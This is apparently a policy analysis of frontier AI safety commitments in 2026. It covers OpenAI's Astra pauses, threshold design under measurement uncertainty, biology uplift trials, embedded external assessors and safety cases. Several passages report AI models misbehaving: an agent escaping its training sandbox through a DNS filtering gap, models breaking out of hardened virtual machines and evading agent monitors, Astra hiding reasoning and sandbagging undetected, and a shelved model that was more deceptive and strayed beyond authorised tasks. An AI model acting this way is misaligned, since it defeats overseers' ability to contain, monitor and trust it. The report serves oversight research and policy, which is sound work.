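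Because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI began monitoring the model whenever it used tools from 7 August, in addition to the monitoring it already required for training and evaluations. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and cyber-related work, so a "significant number" of workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI delayed the large training run both because it wanted stronger evidence that its models were behaving as intended and because it wanted a more secure place to train them.

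News coverage gave the framework more of the credit for the pause. Fortune said the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at Critical, and reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. It also wrote that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, although the company had so far said only that the model might be. Sam Altman encouraged the view that OpenAI was keeping a promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

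### Did OpenAI comply with the Critical clause?

It is uncertain when the duty to halt began. The framework requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI did not confirm until 1 September that its model had done so. If the duty began only then, the August pauses went beyond what the halt clause required. But in February OpenAI had applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule out High. If it had treated the Critical threshold the same way, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August. Axios reported that day that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, although the framework's word is "halt".

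OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra at that point. It said its new security measures were there "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". On 18 August OpenAI reported that some of Astra's training and evaluations already met the new requirements, while others were still paused. A strict reading of "halt further development" would rule out even the training that OpenAI permitted.

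Continuing some of the work is defensible. Training a model to respect security restrictions and testing whether it does are both forms of development, so a complete stop would have delayed work that might make Astra safer. OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. But the framework has no exception for such work, although OpenAI could have included one in 2025.

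The clause lets development resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't require OpenAI to publish them. By 18 August the company had defined stronger requirements for isolating its models from the internet and from each other. It had also set a procedure for serious security alerts. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

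These measures are much more specific than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", but OpenAI described them as examples of what it was putting in place. Before resuming the large run, it did not publish a security list for Critical like the one for High, though it may have had one internally. Without knowing what the Critical standard contained or when OpenAI adopted it, outsiders can't tell whether any Astra work continued while the framework required a halt.

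OpenAI also had to minimise the risk sufficiently during development and before release. It announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so it never officially had a Critical model with inadequate protection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbroken requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps inspired by the Hugging Face breach to test whether a model would attack nearby security systems instead of solving its task. Sol attacked them in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none.

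OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning for signs of dangerous intentions, and here the results were less favourable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI noted that Astra was better behaved overall and that these findings came largely from tests in which people told it to hide. Still, the framework's appendix lists reasoning that people can faithfully follow as a possible safeguard against misalignment, and Astra, the company's first Critical model, was weaker than its predecessor in this respect.

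OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had only predicted the update. But the company then had to work out what the Critical safeguards should be while it was already developing a model that needed them.

The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI complied with the Critical clause. OpenAI did delay valuable work at considerable cost. Anthropic, by contrast, had said days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its August report, as Axios pointed out. California would probably have struggled to enforce OpenAI's halt clause anyway, because by August the company had a separate compliance document with no rule for halting.

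### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the public internet. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to access a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not do this.

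OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any other use of them with tools. It planned to resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its defences further. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was the company's second pause in three months.

This pause resembled the halt described in the framework more closely than the August one did, but the framework didn't require it. If safeguards appear to be failing, OpenAI must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't have to stop work, so the company did more than it had promised. The incident also casts doubt on OpenAI's earlier confidence in its safeguards. In August it had described network controls designed so that a single compromised workload or service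 could not give a model unauthorised internet access, but a month later an agent got out through a gap in the filtering.

OpenAI then used its own models to look for other weaknesses. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. In the same post, the company described resuming frontier training with stronger defences. The exercise was meant to find such weaknesses, but it also showed that containment had needed much more work than OpenAI had understood when it restarted its large run in August.

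OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving it was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than keeping many of the promises in its framework would have been. But the April 2025 framework has no pass mark for deception or for staying within authorised limits, so outsiders could not have used it to object if OpenAI had released the model.

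### Is there a new framework?

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was also "working on a framework to codify" the safety documentation it thought companies should need before continuing frontier training runs. It does not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

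OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safety measures in research, internal use and public release. The company wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Someone with access to the system could test that figure by timing a shutdown, but it doesn't specify when OpenAI must stop a model.

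On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described OpenAI's plan for thresholds that several developers would share. The company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, which had declined with Astra. It has not yet specified the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

OpenAI set no date for finishing the new framework, so nobody can show that it is late. The 2025 text requires a review at least once a year, but an internal review would satisfy that requirement, and the company commits only to "potentially update" the document. Until a new version appears, OpenAI's public rule for its next Critical model is still to halt development until it has specified safeguards, and it has published no standard for what those safeguards must achieve.

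## How can a threshold be written when the measurement is uncertain?

A company can write a testable threshold for a danger it can't measure exactly, as long as it decides in advance what an unclear result will mean. The science often can't yet show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the best defence of vague guidance. But a company that doesn't decide beforehand how much error it will accept, and who must act when the evidence is mixed, will decide after seeing the result.

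### The zone of ambiguity

The "zone of ambiguity" that led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards came from the limits of its tests. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, but that passing them wasn't strong evidence of high risk.

Quick tests were more useful when models failed them. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), explained that companies had relied on showing that their models were not yet capable of serious harm. To establish an upper limit on a model's ability, testers have to give it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, and such tasks were getting difficult to invent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that by late 2025, every frontier model the institute tested gave better advice on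 fixing failed experiments than human experts did.

Not everyone thinks the evidence is ambiguous. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Anthropic has also become more certain about its first threshold. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, but "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

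### Trials in real laboratories

Researchers can get better evidence by putting beginners in a laboratory and testing whether AI helps them. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) did this with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Both groups had to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

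Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. With groups this small, one person's luck could explain the difference. The researchers recommended that future studies focus on how AI helps people and where they get stuck, rather than on statistical significance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run at the research group Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and nobody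 taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The AI models had no safety classifiers to block their answers.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent). Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or substantially helped them.

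The trial was also less sensitive than planned. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI helps beginners much more with work on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI got over 17 percent of biology questions right, compared with about 5 percent without it. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. A company whose threshold refers only to "uplift" can choose whichever kind of study suits it.

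The models in the Active Site trial were soon out of date. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. By the time the researchers published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later analyzed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks, assembling DNA. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for it, only 29 ended up using the right pieces of DNA and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. Many participants had therefore gone wrong before their lab skills could make a difference, partly because the AI gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, so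 a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

Writing for METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's co-authors proposed running similar trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, but it took four people more than a year. Twice-yearly trials would still lag behind new models. That delay may be tolerable if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not if it has published the weights.

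A trial with inconclusive results can still provide good evidence that a model is below a precise threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If a company had set its threshold at a fivefold uplift, the Active Site trial would have been good evidence that mid-2025 models were below it, because the upper end of the trial's interval was 2.62. The same trial could not have shown whether the models had crossed a threshold defined only as "meaningful" help.

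### When a score is too close to the limit

The simplest case is a numerical score near a numerical limit, such as the 49 percent rate of lying that xAI reported against its 50 percent limit. Suppose a model lies on 490 of 1,000 test questions. Those questions are a sample of the ones testers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, depends on the measured rate p and the number of questions n:

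standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 46 to 52 percent. The 50 percent limit falls inside that range, so nobody can say with confidence whether the model meets the limit. If the model's true rate is 49 percent, it would score 50 percent or more on about a quarter of fresh sets of 1,000 questions.

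The company could instead promise that the upper end of the plausible range will be below 50 percent. Because only a high rate of lying matters here, it can use a one-sided 95 percent bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors above the score:

score + 1.645 × standard error < 50%

The highest score that satisfies this is about 47.4 percent. A model that scored 49 percent would fail, because its upper bound would be about 51.6 percent.

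This rule rewards thorough testing. With 100 questions, a model must score about 42 percent or less to pass, but with 10,000 it can score up to 49.2 percent. A plain 50 percent limit rewards less testing, because a model just over the limit is more likely to pass a short, noisy test than a long one.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI models 20 decisions from real laboratory records and marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria. If the roughly 420 marks were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 36 to 46 percent. The published interval is wider, at 34 to 48 percent, probably because a model that misreads a case loses several marks at once. A commitment should therefore specify how the company will calculate the margin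 of error.

The threshold also needs to specify the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 51 percent has about a 26 percent chance of scoring below 50 percent on one set of questions. If the company could try three fresh sets and report the best result, the chance would rise to 60 percent. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise enough. A company that committed to a stopping rule like this could not stop testing just because it had a favourable score.

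### Four ways to write the trigger

A company can write the trigger as a point score, a confidence bound, an early-warning level or a "cannot rule out" rule. The table applies the first three to the 50 percent limit on lying, using a test of 1,000 independent questions. It also includes a rule that the company acts only once the test shows with 95 percent confidence that the model is over the limit. Any action on a model with a true rate of 46 percent is a false alarm because the model is within the limit, while a model with a true rate of 51 percent is over it.

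| Rule | Company acts if the score is | Chance of a false alarm (true rate 46%) | Chance of missing a breach (true rate 51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point score | 50% or more | Under 1% | 26% |
| Upper confidence bound | Above 47.4% | 19% | 1% |
| Early-warning level at 40% | Above 40% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| Proof that the model is over the limit | Above 52.6% | Almost 0% | 84% |

A threshold on a point score is the easiest rule to check, and it works well when a model is far from the limit. Near the limit, whether a model passes depends partly on luck. A threshold on a confidence bound catches nearly all models that are over the limit but also stops some that are under it.

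An early-warning level would be too strict if every alarm stopped a release, so it makes more sense as a trigger for a less drastic response, such as a fuller evaluation or preparation of stronger safeguards. The buffer between the warning level and the threshold can also allow for progress between two tests, whereas a confidence bound on today's score covers only the uncertainty in that score. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) recommended a larger buffer than Anthropic used at the time, so that models would need stricter protection even at lower estimated risk.

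Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the company must act unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. This extends the confidence bound to evidence that doesn't fit into one score, such as trials, expert judgement and attacks by testers. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it tightened security because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Kasirzadeh likewise argued that at higher levels of danger, developers should have to prove that a model is safe.

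The burden of proof affects a company's incentive to research its model's risks. The company can benefit from doing less research if critics must prove that the model is dangerous. But if the company must prove that the model is safe, uncertainty can delay the release, which makes a $1.9 million trial easier to justify.

But "cannot rule out" can be as vague as "meaningful". Nobody can rule out a danger with complete certainty, so the rule has to specify how much doubt is acceptable. For example, Anthropic's judgement in September about weapons that don't yet exist came with "some uncertainty". If any doubt counts, the company would have had to act as if the model had reached the higher threshold, but not if the standard is the most likely answer.

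One way to choose the standard is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose stronger safeguards cost F and would prevent a loss of M if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the probability of danger is greater than F ÷ M. If the safeguards cost $500 million and the loss would be $50 billion, both invented figures, the company should add them at any probability above 1 percent. The company would pay for the safeguards, but most of the loss would fall on the public, so a company that counted only its own losses would require a higher probability before acting.

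False alarms also harm people outside the company. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent to reduce false positives. The company still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A trigger that brings in blunt safeguards too early can obstruct much legitimate research, and it gives the company a reason to loosen them later.

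### Errors that more questions won't fix

Asking more questions reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct a test that consistently underestimates the model. One common cause is weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out what the model can do. AISI improved the tools and instructions around one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, about six times the standard error in the 1,000-question example. Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints could reveal knowledge that models had failed to use when choosing experiments.

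People can also fail to get the most out of a model. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Someone determined to build a weapon might spend much longer learning to use it well.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A confidence interval around a sandbagged score does not show how far the score falls below the model's real ability. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, and its methods for detecting this became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists, as a limitation of its assessment, the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

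Companies can also tune a model to a known test, deliberately or by accident. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, bans companies from training on its evaluations and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't work on individual questions. This protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are any good.

No formula can convert these problems into a reliable margin of error. A commitment can still require specific precautions, such as spending a minimum number of hours on elicitation, testing a version of the model without refusals, and using a private test. Outsiders could then check whether the company took them, though they couldn't be sure the precautions worked.

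### Rewriting a real clause

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on what counts as "meaningful" help to novices, and the response to crossing it depends on what "sufficiently" minimises the risk. The redraft below turns the clause into a "cannot rule out" rule with numbers. The figures are illustrative, and a company would need to defend its own.

| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company treats every new frontier model as High unless a laboratory trial shows that it raises novices' success rate by less than 15 percentage points |
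| Measurement | At least 75 novices per group attempt a harmless workflow, using either the model without refusals or the internet without AI. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference in completing all core tasks must be below 15 points |
| Response | No outside release until independent experts have spent 20 hours trying to break the safeguards without finding an attack that works on more than 5% of a private set of forbidden requests |
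| Deadline | The company completes these steps before release. A trial result expires after 12 months, and covers a newer model only if that model scores no more than 5 points higher on a private test hard enough that neither model comes close to full marks |
| Observer | An outside laboratory registers the trial plan in advance and publishes the result, and the outside experts publish theirs |
| Amendment | The company gives 90 days' public notice, and changes don't apply to models already in training |
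| Consequence | If the company breaks the rule, it announces this within five days and withdraws the model until it complies |

The 15-point figure is METR's example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. It also matches the gap that experts and forecasters predicted for the Active Site trial, 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Based on the trial's actual results for the core tasks, the upper bound would be about 5 points, so mid-2025 models would have qualified for the exemption.

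The choice of outcome matters as much as the number. If the clause had used success at growing cells instead, the same trial would have given an upper bound of about 26 points, and the models would have stayed under High safeguards. A company that could choose the outcome after seeing the data could pick the one that gave the answer it wanted.

The 20-hour test would be hard to pass. AISI has found attacks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests in every system it has tested. When it compared two models released six months apart, finding such an attack took ten minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. A company might fail the 20-hour test repeatedly and have to delay a useful model.

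The redraft would also leave some dangers uncovered. The Active Site trial excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. A trial of novices is weak evidence of how much a model helps trained biologists, who need less help to do serious harm. METR's post recommends starting pilot studies with experts now, because trials with experts will be harder to design.

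## Who could write and check commitments other than the companies?

Outside assessors, independent standard-setters and regulators could take over parts of the work. Outsiders have already found problems that AI companies had missed, but the companies still decide who may investigate and what they may examine. No outside body with legal authority yet writes the standards that assessors would check companies against. Nuclear power and medical research dealt with similar problems because someone controlled something people needed, such as a licence to run a reactor or publication in a leading journal.

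### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a check just before release could not have prevented it.

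On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to admit outside evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
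| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that show up inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

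These terms are better than those of a year earlier. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and the contract's terms were themselves confidential. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce now has editorial control over its report. OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce may tell the public if the removals affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, and OpenAI cannot ask it for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

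The remaining restrictions are substantial. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though a dangerous model is internal before it is released. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, which may deter employees with bad news from making contact.

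Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the pilot for its choice of assessors but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House pact and didn't mention the pledge. Because Altman had not defined "employee-like", it is hard to say exactly how far short the company fell.

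If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. That committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report, so someone above the executives will at least see the evidence. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine also have duties to a business that wants to release its models.

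The first public dispute began within three weeks. Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment, and researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

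Outsiders can't settle that argument without seeing the agreement. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo had made the right to describe the limits of its work an essential condition of the pilot. Under terms like those of 2025, Apollo might have needed OpenAI's permission to complain.

### What outside checks have achieved

The best evidence for deep access comes from a shorter exercise, described in METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. An outsider could not have discovered that gap by reading the company's published framework. OpenAI now monitors every such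 run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports also show that an invited reviewer can reach unwelcome conclusions. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led some people to call for new regulation. But Anthropic did not have to change its plans because of either review, and a reviewer without the power to stop a company influences it mainly by making its weak arguments embarrassing.

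Outside review gives a company less to gain from an optimistic internal report, because the reviewer may read the evidence and disagree in public. But the reviewer also has a reason to be lenient, since the company decides whether to invite it back. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors reported more truthfully after researchers stopped letting factories choose and pay them. Transluce has addressed the payment problem, but OpenAI still approves individual staff members and decides whether to grant each request for more access.

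*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. Software security researchers have long allowed one, but often with a fixed limit. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days. Without such a limit, a company could delay an awkward report by saying the repair was unfinished.

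The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, is trying to turn these arrangements into a profession. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check a company continuously, with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. A company that announced an audit would have to say which level it had passed, which would help customers tell a brief review from a thorough one. AVERI's plans don't yet settle who pays for the audits, and most companies have little reason to buy the demanding version.

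### Safety cases

An assessor needs something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. Britain, for example, began requiring them from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

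A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this training run won't cause serious harm outside the company", and supports it with smaller claims that together should establish it. The company might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch an attempt to escape, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of an attempted break-out. A critic can then attack one claim without proving that the whole system is dangerous.

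OpenAI's September breach was enough to refute a written claim of this kind, that the model could not reach the internet, so nobody had to argue about whether the safeguards were "appropriate".

Apollo's four claims vary in how easy they are to refute. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, which a single clear record of an attempt would disprove. Another, that training did not give models an incentive to do so, is harder to refute because people must first agree on what counts as an incentive. An assessor who sees only one part of one model's training also can't establish that claim for the rest, which is why the dispute over scope matters.

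On 28 September, while its wider pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. The guidelines also include several checks on the people who write the argument, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
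- Senior leaders then review it. They include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- The company prepares a plan to pause all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the claims hold.

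The veto changes the incentive most. Under these guidelines, one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group's agreement. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to change them. No outsider could yet prove that the company had broken them.

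*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses using safety cases in both self-regulation and government regulation. The two differ in who decides whether the argument is good enough. A safety case can be precise enough to refute and still be useless if nobody seriously tries to refute it, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The contractor had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". People involved had treated the document as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

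### Who should write the standard?

Even an honest auditor achieves little if the company has promised almost nothing. Gallagher argues that most reform proposals focus on auditing and neglect the standards auditors would apply. An audit against a compliance document that requires little could increase public confidence without making any model safer.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe safeguards, according to Gallagher. He thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, the AI policy publication Transformer similarly argued that the law should make companies adopt if-then commitments and keep them, but that it was premature to specify their content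 because too little was known about which abilities to look for and how to test for them.

Much of this argument is convincing. If a legislature had written Anthropic's 2023 evaluation schedule into law, it would have needed a new bill to change the three-month interval, which Anthropic soon found too short. But the argument is about which technical details a law should contain, so it isn't a reason to let a company avoid saying how it would respond to a dangerous result. Legislators could require companies to state a trigger, a response and a deadline without choosing the numbers themselves.

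Gallagher would instead have an independent expert body write the details, as in US accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), founded in 1973, writes US accounting rules under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its members work full time and cut ties with their former employers. Since 2002 its money has come mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so no company can threaten to withdraw a donation. When an independent body writes the rules, a company can no longer make its audit easier by promising less.

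Even an independent standard-setter can give way to political pressure. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies count stock options for employees as an expense, which would have cut many reported profits. Companies lobbied Congress, and the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal. The board settled for disclosure in footnotes. It required the expense in 2004, after Enron's collapse had made lenient accounting less popular. An AI standard that threatened to delay a major model would probably meet at least as much resistance.

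Accountants also measure money in units that everyone accepts, while people still disagree about how to measure how much a model helps with weapons. A new body could begin with easier matters, such as what a test report must contain. OpenAI itself called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* in September 2026.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose using several private regulators instead of one standard-setter. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license the regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which could help rules keep up with the technology.

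Private regulators might also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave many bad securities top ratings. Hadfield and Clark would guard against this by letting the government revoke a regulator's licence. That should work where failures are common enough to count, but it is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lenient regulator might have a clean record for years before anything went wrong.

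No country has tried this for frontier AI. Ball proposed something similar in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that choose to take part, and in return those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. So Ball's preference for a non-prescriptive law doesn't mean he wants companies to write every standard themselves.

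### What could the law add?

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had just spent heavily on such measures. A legal requirement would make its largest competitors pay for them too, so being careful would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage.

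Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, warned that the costs could form a "moat" against smaller developers. OpenAI had made a similar point when it opposed state rules in 2025. The danger seems limited while the main duties apply only to the largest companies, but legislators could later extend them. A bigger worry for testability is that "monitoring" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate safeguards". The law already sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents, generally 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It could also specify which training runs a company must monitor and how quickly staff must answer an alert.

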